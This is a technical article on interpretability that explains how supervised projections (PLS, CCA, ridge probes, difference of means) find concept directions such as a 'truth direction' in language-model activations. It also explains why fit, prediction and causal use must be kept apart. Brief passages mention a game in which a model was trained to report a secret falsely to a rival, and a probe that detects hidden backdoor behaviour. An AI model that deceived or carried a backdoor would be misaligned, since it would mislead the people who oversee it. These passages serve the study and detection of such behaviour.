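# When supervised projections find concept directions that a neural network does not use

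## What a claim about a concept direction asserts

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for a given input. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to learn what the network represents, such as whether a statement is true or what year a person was born. A common method is to collect labelled inputs, record the numbers the network computes for each, and fit a direction in the space of those numbers so that an input's position along it predicts the label. The fit nearly always produces a direction. Sometimes the network's behaviour depends on that direction, but it can also reflect an accident of the sample or a real regularity that plays no part in what the network does.

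### Activations, directions and probes

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through its layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. The running sum is called the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a channel that all the layers share. An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each residual stream activation. Each of these activations is therefore a point in 4,096-dimensional space,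 and taking one from each of a thousand statements gives a cloud of a thousand points.

A direction in that space is also a list of 4,096 numbers, *w*. Multiplying its entries by those of an activation *h* and adding up the products gives a single score, *w*ᵀ*h*, for where *h* lies along the direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to such directions, so that the score tracks how strongly the concept is present and adding a multiple of the direction to the activation shifts the network's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weaker one that covers only some. The weaker version is much easier to defend, because some networks arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) cite that case in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis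 Needs a Group Action* and argue that the hypothesis is a family of claims, because some researchers use "direction" to mean a displacement to add to an activation and others use it to mean a set of weights for reading one.

The usual tool for finding such weights is a *probe*, a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from activations while the network itself stays fixed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to studies of word embeddings from 2015. The example throughout will be a direction said to mark true statements. Poulis and colleagues took a mix of true and false sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", recorded the activation at the final full stop, and fitted a logistic regression. They call its weight vector the truth direction of that layer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also tried a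 simpler method on the LLaMA-2 models, subtracting the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. In both cases the word "truth" comes from the labels used to compute the direction, and it remains to be shown whether it also describes something in the network.

### Looking with the labels and without them

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. It uses no labels, so if true and false statements separate along one of these directions, the separation was discovered rather than fitted to labels. Marks and Tegmark saw this in the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, where the first two components separated true statements from false ones. However, they had held the topic and sentence template constant within each dataset, so little besides truth could vary. When they read activations at the last word of the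 statement instead of at the punctuation, the leading components sometimes grouped the statements by that word. For example, all the statements ending in "China" clustered together, whether they were true or false.

PCA can thus miss a concept that accounts for only a small share of the variance, and Barez and colleagues report that it generally trails simple supervised baselines at locating concepts. A *supervised projection* is a map from activations to one or a few dimensions that is chosen using labels. Partial least squares (PLS) picks directions whose scores have the largest covariance with the labels, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) picks those whose scores have the largest correlation with them. Linear discriminants and probes use other criteria. In *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) ask whether the subspace fitted by PLS,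 supervised variants of PCA or linear probes predicts the label better than chance. Supervised projections are more sensitive, but clean clusters in their plots are weaker evidence. A plot of PLS scores can look identical to a plot of PCA scores and still be much less informative, because PLS is designed to separate the labels.

### Five claims in one sentence

The sentence "the model has a truth direction" can assert any of five things.

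| Claim | What it asserts of the truth direction | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | In the sample at hand, true statements score higher than false ones | The scores overlap even in the fitting data |
| Prediction | The direction also sorts statements that took no part in the fit | Accuracy on such statements falls to chance or below |
| Learning | The network acquired the information in training | An untrained copy of the network, or the wording alone, predicts the labels equally well |
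| Identification | This particular axis stands for truth | Quite different axes predict the labels equally well |
| Use | The network's answers depend on the position of the activation along the direction | Moving activations along it changes the answers no more than moving them along a random direction |

Papers often establish one of these claims but state another as their conclusion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this among four basic failures of the field. In its example, a linear probe can decode a concept, and researchers then report that the network computes it.

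When each activation has 4,096 numbers, some direction will fit almost any labelling of a few hundred statements, even a random one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that probes can pick up spurious correlations as well as real ones because activations are high-dimensional.

Prediction is a stronger claim, but it is incomplete without a description of the new data. Poulis and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn true statement scores above a randomly drawn false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one. From layer 4 on, their probes were nearly perfect on held-out sentences of the kind used in training. In layers 4 to 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Marks and Tegmark had already suggested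 that such a direction might track how closely two things are associated. Beijing and China are closely associated whether a sentence affirms or denies the link. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers, so a prediction claim can be true for one layer and kind of sentence but false for nearby layers or similar sentences.

More held-out data of the same kind does not solve this problem, as an experiment in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows. A language model learned a game in which it should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe fitted to those trials could be reading either. On rival trials, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer. Someone who took it for a truth probe would conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing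 it. But a probe fitted to both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. This second probe also had about twice as many examples to learn from, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from including trials on which the two labels differ.

Supporting the learning claim requires ruling out two other explanations. The first is the architecture, since *The Dead Salmons* obtained above-chance predictions of sentiment from a language model with random weights. The second is the input, since predicting a label that the wording gives away requires no network. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four influential probing studies, one of them about truth, against what the text alone predicts, and found that some of their claims hold while the text largely accounts for others. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in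 *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out how training could produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, so telling the two apart helps to predict what comes next. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false along a line. This result shows that the mechanism is possible in a toy model, with some corroboration in pretrained ones, but it does not establish where any given direction in a large model came from.

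Identification deserves more attention than it gets. When PLS or CCA extracts several components, rotating them within the space they span leaves every prediction unchanged. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki prove this for their tests and conclude that a rotated axis, however easy to interpret, has no significance beyond that of the whole subspace. A single direction has a related problem. If we rewrite every activation in new coordinates, *h*′ = *Ah*, with *A* an invertible matrix, the weights *w* that give the same score become *A*⁻ᵀ*w*, but a displacement *v* becomes *Av*. Yao and colleagues conclude that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object even when they are stored as the same list of numbers, and that equating them requires an assumption about how to measure angles and lengths. Some papers do keep these claims separate. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports probes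 that detect unsupported passages in news summaries with an F₁ score of 0.98 (a measure that balances misses against false alarms, with a maximum of 1), but adds that this result does not establish that the direction is unique or causal.

Marks and Tegmark tested the use claim directly. They showed LLaMA-2-13B a few statements about Spanish vocabulary, each followed by TRUE or FALSE, and then a new false statement for the model to judge. While the model processed that statement, they added a truth direction to its activations. A score of 0 means that the addition changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The direction found by logistic regression on sentences about cities scored 0.13, while the difference of means from the same sentences scored 0.77. The two directions were about equally accurate at classifying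 the Spanish statements, so accuracy neither singled out one direction nor showed which one mattered to the model's answer.

A direction can also affect a model's output without classifying the concept well. Marks and Tegmark fitted a direction to separate likely from unlikely text, using no true or false statements. It classified truth poorly overall but still scored 0.70 as an intervention. They suspect this is because true statements in the Spanish set are also the probable ones (the correlation is 0.95 in the 70-billion-parameter model).

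### Spurious and unused directions

These distinctions separate two kinds of failure. A *spurious direction* fits the labels in the sample but fails on new data, so the fit claim is true and the prediction claim is false. An *unused direction* predicts the label on new data, but the behaviour under study does not depend on it. Testing on held-out data will show that a direction is spurious, but no amount of held-out data can show that a direction is unused, because unused directions predict well by definition.

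It is easy to construct cases in which a probe finds a direction that the network does not use. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help the network with its task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the activations. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) starts with text classifiers that do not use a certain concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's task, a probe for it stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, as it should. When the two were correlated in the data, the probe's accuracy rose with the correlation, because the probe was using the task feature to predict the concept.

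A claim that a network uses a direction always means that it uses the direction for a particular behaviour on particular inputs. The figure of 0.77 is for choosing between two words, after a prompt that asks for that choice, on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Finding out whether the same model depends on the same direction when it summarises an article or answers a customer would take a separate experiment. Results also vary between models. In LLaMA-2-70B, the figures for the two directions were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. Barez and colleagues point out that a behaviour may survive the removal of a direction because the network holds the information elsewhere or reaches the answer by another route, so it is easier to confirm that a network uses a direction than to rule it out.

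Not every purpose requires the claim that the network uses the direction. A monitor that flags dangerous inputs only has to predict well on the inputs it will meet, and by that standard Barez and colleagues count a probe for hidden backdoor behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99, as a legitimate success. They also list evaluating alignment or safety from probing results as an inappropriate use of probes. These positions are compatible because judging a model honest usually depends on the claim that the network uses the direction, as well as on accurate prediction.

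### Why chemometrics is a fitting source of practice

Chemists faced the statistical half of this problem long before language models existed. Chemometrics is the use of statistics and computing to extract information from chemical measurements. Svante Wold coined the word for a grant application in 1971, according to ChemistryViews' *History of Chemometrics*. In a typical case, a chemist wants to predict the protein content of a grain sample from its absorbance of near-infrared light at hundreds or thousands of wavelengths. Neighbouring wavelengths carry nearly the same signal, and samples are few because each one needs a laboratory analysis to label it. Ordinary regression breaks down under these conditions. Herman Wold had invented partial least squares (PLS) in the 1970s, and his son Svante and Harald Martens adapted it for regression in the early 1980s, as Davies recounts in *Uncertainty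 testing in PLS regression*. Wold, Martens and Wold (1983) described the problem as solved in the title of their paper, *The multivariate calibration problem in chemistry solved by the PLS method*. By the time Wold, Sjöström and Eriksson published *PLS-regression* in 2001, the method was valued for its ability to handle many noisy and collinear variables.

Activation datasets resemble tables of spectra in that both have thousands of correlated columns and often only a few hundred labelled rows. Chemometrics has worked with such tables for decades, and interpretability can borrow some of its practices, such as strictly separating building a model (which chemometricians call "calibration") from testing it. Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, calls a model overfit when it captures patterns that exist only in the data used to build it, and insists that the test resemble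 the model's eventual application. Chemometrics doesn't have to ask whether a pattern is used, because nothing downstream of a spectrum reads it in order to act. A chemist measuring protein only needs the model to predict correctly on next year's harvest. Chemometrics can therefore help test claims about fit and prediction, and to some extent identification, but evidence about use has to come from experiments on the network.

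## How PLS, CCA and their relatives choose a direction

Partial least squares, canonical correlation analysis, linear discriminants and ridge probes all compute their directions from the same two summaries of the data: how each activation coordinate varies with the label, and how the coordinates vary with one another. The methods differ mainly in how much they use the second summary, which is enough to make them return very different directions from the same activations.

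The *n* activations form the rows of a matrix *X*, with one column per coordinate, and the labels form a vector *y*. The columns of *X* and the vector *y* are centered to have mean zero. The vector *c* = *X*ᵀ*y*/*n* lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label. The matrix Σ = *X*ᵀ*X*/*n* has the variances of the coordinates on its diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. The scores along a direction *w* are *t* = *Xw*. Their covariance with the label is *w*ᵀ*c* and their variance is *w*ᵀΣ*w*.

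### PLS maximises covariance

The first PLS direction is the unit vector *w* that maximizes *w*ᵀ*c*. The length must be fixed because doubling *w* doubles the covariance. The maximum occurs when *w* points the same way as *c*, so *w* = *c*/‖*c*‖, which is proportional to *X*ᵀ*y*. Each coordinate's weight is therefore proportional to its own covariance with the label, regardless of the other coordinates, and the calculation does not use Σ.

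*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) applied PLS to numbers that a language model can recall. They asked Llama 2 questions such as what year Karl Popper was born, then used the activation at the last token of the name as a row of *X* and the model's answer as the corresponding entry of *y*. They chose PLS over principal component analysis because they wanted directions that vary together with the model's output.

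PLS finds a second component by deflation, which means subtracting what the first component accounts for and repeating the procedure on the remainder. Regressing each column of *X* on the scores *t* gives a vector of slopes *p* = *X*ᵀ*t*/(*t*ᵀ*t*), and regressing the label on *t* gives a slope *q* = *y*ᵀ*t*/(*t*ᵀ*t*). The remainders are *X*₁ = *X* − *tp*ᵀ and *y*₁ = *y* − *qt*, and the second direction is proportional to *X*₁ᵀ*y*₁. PLS finds further components the same way.

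Deflation makes the directions after the first depend on Σ. As Lenartowicz and Plisiecki note, the first *K* directions span the same space as *c*, Σ*c*, Σ²*c* and so on up to Σ^(*K*−1)*c*, so the fit reflects more of how the coordinates vary together with each added component. With enough components, it converges to ordinary least squares. Even when the label depends on a single weighted sum of the coordinates, correlations among them can make several components necessary, so a second or third component does not have to represent a second or third concept. A later section discusses how many components to keep.

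### CCA maximises correlation

The correlation of the scores with the label is their covariance divided by both standard deviations, *w*ᵀ*c* / (√(*w*ᵀΣ*w*) · *s*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the label. The length of *w* now cancels out. To find the best *w*, change coordinates to *v* = Σ^½*w*. The variance of the scores becomes ‖*v*‖² and their covariance with the label becomes *v*ᵀΣ^(−½)*c*, so the problem is the PLS problem again and has the solution *v* ∝ Σ^(−½)*c*. Changing back gives

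*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹*c*.

The change of coordinates is called whitening because it gives the data the same variance in every direction. *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares* (Helmer, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) describes CCA in these terms, as a method that disregards the variance structure within each dataset.

With a single label, CCA finds the same direction as least-squares linear regression. The weights that minimise ‖*y* − *Xw*‖² satisfy *X*ᵀ*Xw* = *X*ᵀ*y*, so *w* = Σ⁻¹*c*. Both methods need Σ to have an inverse, which it lacks when there are more coordinates than samples, as the next section explains.

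CCA maximizes the correlation between the scores and the label, while PLS maximizes their covariance. Covariance is correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the scores and the label. Since the label's standard deviation is fixed, PLS can raise the covariance by finding scores that correlate more strongly with the label or scores that vary more, but greater variance alone doesn't raise CCA's criterion.

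### An example with two coordinates

Suppose a network's activations have two coordinates that are uncorrelated with each other. The first has variance 100 and covariance 1 with the label, the second has variance 1 and covariance 0.5 with the label, and the label has variance 1. Dividing each covariance by the standard deviations gives a correlation with the label of 0.1 for the first coordinate (1 divided by 10) and 0.5 for the second, so the second is the better single predictor of the label.

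PLS points along *c* = (1, 0.5), so it gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second. The covariance of the resulting scores with the label is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. Their variance is 1² × 100 + 0.5² × 1 = 100.25, so their standard deviation is about 10. Their correlation with the label is therefore about 0.125, compared with 0.5 for the second coordinate alone.

CCA divides each covariance by the variance of the coordinate and points along (0.01, 0.5). Along this direction, the covariance is 0.01 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.26 and the variance is 0.01² × 100 + 0.5² × 1 = 0.26, so the correlation is 0.26/√0.26 = 0.51, the highest of any direction. PLS reaches the same correlation with a second component, because two components span the whole plane and therefore give the least-squares fit.

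When the coordinates are uncorrelated, PLS weights each one by its correlation with the label *times* its standard deviation, and CCA weights it by the correlation *divided by* the standard deviation. PLS therefore gives more weight to high-variance coordinates, and CCA to low-variance ones. This does not harm CCA's predictions, because a coordinate contributes its weight times its standard deviation to the scores, which is 0.1 for the first coordinate and 0.5 for the second. It matters more when someone adds the weight vector to an activation, because this moves the activation almost entirely along the second coordinate, where the network's own activations hardly vary.

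PLS also tilts toward high-variance directions in simulated data. Helmer and colleagues generated datasets with a known true association and found that PLS weights strongly resembled the first principal component, especially in small samples, whereas CCA weights did not.

### Two classes: the steering vector and the discriminant

Many concept labels are binary. Suppose *y* is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, a share π of the statements are true, and the average activations of the two groups are μ₁ and μ₀. Centring turns the labels into 1 − π and −π, and the covariance vector becomes

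*c* = π(1 − π)μ₁ − (1 − π)πμ₀ = π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The first PLS direction for two classes is therefore the difference of the class means, even if the classes differ in size. Marks and Tegmark computed this vector for truth, and it is also the usual "steering vector" that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses it for concepts such as valid and invalid arguments, but defines the classes by the model's predictions instead of the correct answers. Papers of this kind rarely mention PLS, but their directions have the same properties as the direction from a one-component PLS fit on unscaled activations.

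The CCA direction for two classes also has an older name, Fisher's linear discriminant, which is the direction that maximises (*w*ᵀδ)² / (*w*ᵀΣ_W *w*), where δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and Σ_W is the average covariance within the classes. This ratio is the squared gap between the class means of the scores, divided by the average variance of the scores within the classes, and it is largest when *w* is proportional to Σ_W⁻¹δ. The CCA weights have the same direction. They satisfy Σ*w* = δ up to scale, and the total covariance is the sum of a part within the classes and a part between them, Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)δδᵀ. Moving the second part to the right-hand side gives Σ_W *w* = δ − π(1 − π)δ(δᵀ*w*), which is a multiple of δ, so *w* is proportional to Σ_W⁻¹δ.

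The discriminant and the difference of means coincide when the activations spread equally in all directions within each class. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) includes a lemma on the angle between the two directions, and studies one through the other in a regime where they are strongly correlated. Logistic regression, the most common probe, has the same ideal direction as the discriminant if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance. With fewer samples than coordinates, it can find a different direction, which approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes as the penalty shrinks to zero.

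### Ridge regression runs from one to the other

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to the least-squares criterion and minimises ‖*y* − *Xw*‖²/*n* + λ‖*w*‖². Its solution is

*w* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹*c*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is the CCA answer. When λ is much larger than any variance in the data, Σ hardly matters and *w* is close to *c*/λ, which is a very short vector in the PLS direction. Wells, Thurimella and Bacallado (2024), in *Regularised Canonical Correlation Analysis*, write the same path with a parameter that runs from 0 to 1, replacing Σ by a weighted average of Σ and *I*. At 0 the method is CCA and at 1 it is PLS.

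In the two-coordinate example the path looks like this, with each direction scaled so that its second entry is 0.5.

| Penalty λ | Direction | Covariance with the label, at unit length | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (CCA) | (0.01, 0.5) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 1 | (0.02, 0.5) | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 10 | (0.10, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 100 | (0.50, 0.5) | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | (0.91, 0.5) | 1.12 | 0.13 |
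| No limit (PLS) | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 0.125 |

The directions for λ = 0 and λ = 10 are about ten degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.98), but the correlation with the label falls from 0.51 to 0.31. A small tilt towards a high-variance coordinate can obscure the signal. A high cosine similarity between two concept directions is therefore poor evidence that they track the label equally well.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions along this path in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used Σ_W in place of Σ, which gives the same directions for two classes, by the argument already used for Fisher's discriminant. For truthfulness and for the sentiment of reviews, they computed the difference of means and 13 directions between it and the discriminant end. The directions worked best as probes when λ was near the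 average variance per coordinate, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts. The difference of means had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89.

Steering showed the opposite pattern. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction could do better just by being applied more strongly. The best steering directions all lay much closer to the difference of means, at penalties of 10 to 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the difference of means did. These results agree with Marks and Tegmark's comparison of logistic regression and the difference of means in LLaMA-2-13B, and extend it to the directions in between.

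The result is less clear for sentiment. An intermediate direction seemed to steer 27 to 56 per cent better than the difference of means, but when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for fitting and steering, the gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. In every one of these comparisons, the best probe and the best steering direction were different vectors. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless steers with the discriminant Σ_W⁻¹δ, on the grounds that it maximises signal relative to noise. That is a reason to use it for reading a concept, but how well it steers still has to be tested. Reading and steering are still related. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering along the difference of means works better for behaviours whose positive and negative examples are well separated along that line.

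The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance per coordinate of about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. A penalty of 1 would put Llama near the PLS end of the path and Gemma near the CCA end, so a ridge probe with λ = 1 is in effect a different method in each model.

### Centring, scaling and very large coordinates

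Without centring, *X*ᵀ*y*/*n* equals the covariance plus the product of the means of *X* and *y*. With labels of 0 and 1, this sum is π times the average activation of the true statements, which mostly reflects what all activations have in common. Centring either *X* or *y* is enough for the first PLS direction, because the product of the means is then zero. Some analyses code the classes as −1 and +1 and skip the centring, but this works only if the classes are equally large. For later components, centring *X* alone is still enough, but centring *y* alone is not, because the slopes *p* then depend on the column means of *X*.

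Scaling changes PLS more than centring does. Standardising divides each column by its standard deviation. In the example, this lowers the first coordinate's covariance with the label from 1 to 0.1. PLS then points along (0.1, 0.5) in the new coordinates, and its correlation with the label rises from 0.125 to 0.51. PLS and CCA agree here after standardising because the coordinates are uncorrelated. Activation coordinates are generally correlated, so even after standardising, PLS still favours directions along which many of them move together.

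CCA gives the same scores with or without standardisation, because its weights change to offset the change of coordinates. PLS scores depend on the units of the coordinates, because PLS uses the difference of means as its reading weights, and that difference is a displacement in the sense of Yao, Li and Liu, so it does not offset the change. Ridge regression also depends on the units, because its penalty treats a weight of 1 the same in every coordinate. The choice to standardise can be hidden in software defaults. The PLS regression routine in scikit-learn, the Python library that Heinzerling and Inui used, standardises the columns by default, so on a binary label it returns the difference of means in standardised coordinates, which is not the usual steering vector.

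In a table of spectra, neighbouring wavelengths often have similar variances. Language models are a harder case because of *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the middle layers of ten models and found that a single principal component held between 70 per cent (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9 per cent (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance, with 97 per cent in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

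A rough calculation shows how much this can affect PLS. If one of 4,096 coordinates has 97 per cent of the variance and the others share the rest equally, its standard deviation is about 364 times that of any other coordinate. PLS would then give it 3.6 times the weight of an ordinary coordinate that predicts the label perfectly, even if its own correlation with the label were only 0.01. Correlations of that size arise by chance in samples of a few thousand statements.

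Delisle and Tan document the same problem in sparse autoencoders, whose criterion also depends on variance. These are small networks that rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of learned directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the leading component. As a remedy, they removed that component before fitting and added it back afterwards. Removing the leading component would work for PLS too, but it would also remove any part of the concept that lies along it.

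The choice of tokens in *X* also matters. Massive activations often sit on the first token of a text. When Delisle and Tan left that position out, the leading component's share fell from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B. Someone who reads activations only at the end of a statement may therefore never encounter the problem in Llama-3.1-8B. Checking the variance of each coordinate takes one line of code, and anyone who reports a PLS direction or a difference of means should do it first.

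### Singular vectors of a cross-covariance matrix

So far *y* has been a single column. With several labels or a second set of activations, *y* becomes a matrix *Y*, and the covariances form a cross-covariance matrix *C* = *X*ᵀ*Y*/*n*. A singular value decomposition of *C* finds a pair of directions, one for *X* and one for *Y*, whose scores have the largest covariance, then a second pair at right angles to the first, and so on. Many authors, including Helmer and colleagues and Wells and colleagues, call this method PLS. Its first direction is the same as in PLS regression, but later ones differ because it never deflates. With a single label, *C* has one column, so the decomposition yields only one direction, *X*ᵀ*y*. CCA whitens both sides and then applies the same decomposition to the matrix Σ_X^(−½) *C* Σ_Y^(−½).

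*Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment* (Qiu et al., 2024) uses the decomposition to edit a model's activations. Given positive demonstrations, such as truthful answers, and negative ones, the method projects activations onto directions that have maximal covariance with the positive demonstrations and minimal covariance with the negative ones. This kind of projection replaces an activation *h* with *UU*ᵀ*h*, where the columns of *U* are the singular vectors to keep, and discards the rest of *h*. The calculation assumes the activations have mean zero. Otherwise, the leading singular vector may mostly reflect the average activation.

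Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use variances in a different way. They start from a weakness of the difference of means. If the examples of a concept also differ from the other examples in topic, length or style, the difference of means includes that too, and steering with it injects the topic along with the concept. Their method needs examples of several concepts. It centres all activations on the average of the class means and computes a scatter matrix *S* for each class, which combines the spread of the class with its distance from the centre. For a target concept *t* it forms

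*A* = *S*_t − *r* × (the average *S* of the other classes),

and takes the leading eigenvectors of *A*, which are the directions along which the target varies more than the others do. The steering vector is the target's displacement from the centre, projected onto those directions. Fisher's discriminant divides by the unwanted variation, whereas this method subtracts it and so does not need to invert a matrix. A massive activation that varies equally in all classes cancels out if *r* is 1.

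Xenos and colleagues tested this idea by planting a confound. For ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they built training sets in which about 90 per cent of the examples came from one topic. The plain displacement then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale up to 2. The projected vector had a cosine similarity of 0.07 with the topic direction and scored 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got by deleting the known topic direction from the plain displacement. This is good evidence that a difference of means can consist mostly of a confound even when it is named after the concept.

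Their method beat all six other steering methods on every combination of four benchmarks and three models. On the emotion benchmark with Qwen3-8B, it scored 80.1 out of 100, against 61.9 for the difference of means. Qiu and colleagues' spectral editing scored 20.9, barely above the unsteered model's 19.7. Part of the lead comes from tuning the number of directions and the weight *r* for each concept. With both held fixed, the method scored lower than one of the others on a personality benchmark in two of the three models.

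### CCA between two sets of activations

Recent work on language models uses CCA more often to compare two sets of activations or scores than to find a single labelled concept. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model's internal signal of how likely it is to be right is related to the confidence it states in words. They fitted a ridge probe for each and found that the two weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

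Scores can be strongly correlated even when the weight vectors are at right angles. In the two-coordinate example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98 because the first coordinate dominates both. Miao and Ungar therefore compared the scores as well. They reduced the activations to 200 principal components, extracted ten directions per concept by repeated ridge regression and deflation, and ran CCA on the scores along the first five for each concept. The largest canonical correlation was between 0.23 and 0.36 in most layers, and its highest value in any layer was 0.40.

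They read these values as weak, and the two signals are far from identical. But "orthogonal" is too strong for a correlation of 0.4. When they removed the ten confidence directions from the activations, the accuracy probe kept between 72 and 96 per cent of its explained variance, depending on the layer, so the two signals overlap a fair amount in some layers. Some of the canonical correlation could also be chance, because CCA searches all combinations of five scores on each side for the best match.

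Generalised CCA handles more than two sets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, used it to look for structure that persists from layer to layer. They gave Llama and Qwen models descriptions of everyday objects, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the activations from which each model went on to name the object. If *X*_ℓ holds the activations of all the descriptions at layer ℓ, generalised CCA looks for one shared set of scores *G* and a projection *W*_ℓ for each layer that minimise

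Σ_ℓ ‖*G* − *X*_ℓ*W*_ℓ‖², subject to *G*ᵀ*G* = *I*,

where the sum runs over the chosen layers. No concept labels enter this formula. The other layers play the part of the labels, and the method favours whatever they have in common. Xu and colleagues set the number of dimensions with a permutation test, and in Llama-3.1 70B the alignment across middle and late layers was close to 1. Some of that follows from the architecture, since the layers share one residual stream and much of what one layer holds is still there in the next. Their case that the model uses this subspace rests on interventions, which come up in a later section.

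When both sets have thousands of coordinates, neither covariance matrix has an inverse, so CCA needs some restriction, such as Miao and Ungar's reduction to 200 components or a ridge penalty. Sparse CCA assumes that only a few coordinates matter. Wu, Rousseau and colleagues (2025) propose a fast version in *Efficient Canonical Correlation Analysis with Sparsity* and test it on an interpretability task and biological data. They warn that the most popular sparse method treats the coordinates within each set as uncorrelated, which can produce misleading associations when they are correlated. Wells and colleagues class that method as a sparse form of PLS, although software and papers often call it CCA. In their simulations it did markedly worse than methods that take the covariances into account. When a paper on activations reports using "CCA", it is therefore worth checking whether the analysis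 divided by the covariance matrix, because without that step the result leans towards high-variance coordinates, as it does with PLS.

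## Why few samples in many dimensions always yield a direction

If 200 statements each have 4,096 numbers and a coin toss supplies the labels, least squares still finds a direction that reproduces every label exactly. The reason is geometric. After centring, the labels of *n* statements are *n* numbers that sum to zero, so they form a point in a space of *n* − 1 dimensions. Each column of *X* is another such point, and the scores *Xw* are a weighted sum of the columns. If the *p* columns are pure noise, their weighted sums fill a randomly oriented *p*-dimensional slice of the space, and least squares picks the point in the slice that lies nearest to the labels. The expected in-sample R², the share of label variance that the fit accounts for, is the slice's share of the dimensions:

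R² = *p*/(*n* − 1).

A hundred noise variables therefore account for about half the variance of 200 random labels. Once *p* reaches *n* − 1, they span the whole space and R² is 1. With still more columns, Σ has no inverse and infinitely many directions fit perfectly, so CCA can give a correlation of 1 with any label. Two sets of noise variables, with *p* and *q* columns, reach a canonical correlation of 1 even sooner, because the subspaces they span must share a line once *p* + *q* reaches *n*.

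A classifier has an easier task because it only needs to put each statement on the correct side of a boundary. Cover's theorem on linear separability implies that a linear boundary in 4,096 dimensions can perfectly separate as many as 8,194 randomly labelled points about half the time.

### PLS on random labels

The first PLS component has the same problem, even though it doesn't search for the best fit. Its weights are proportional to *X*ᵀ*y*, so its scores are proportional to *XX*ᵀ*y*. The entries of *XX*ᵀ are the dot products between activations, with each activation's dot product with itself on the diagonal. If the entries of *X* are independent noise with variance 1, an activation's dot product with itself is about *p*, while its dot product with any other activation averages zero and has a typical size of √*p*.

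Each statement's score is therefore *p* times its own label plus about *n* chance terms. If *y* has length 1, the first part of the score vector has length *p* and the second has a squared length of about *np*. The correlation between the scores and the labels is approximately

*p* / √(*p*² + *np*) = √(*p*/(*p* + *n*)).

A training statement falls on the correct side mainly because its own activation helped set the direction. A new statement's projection contains only chance overlaps with the training activations, so its expected correlation with the label is zero.

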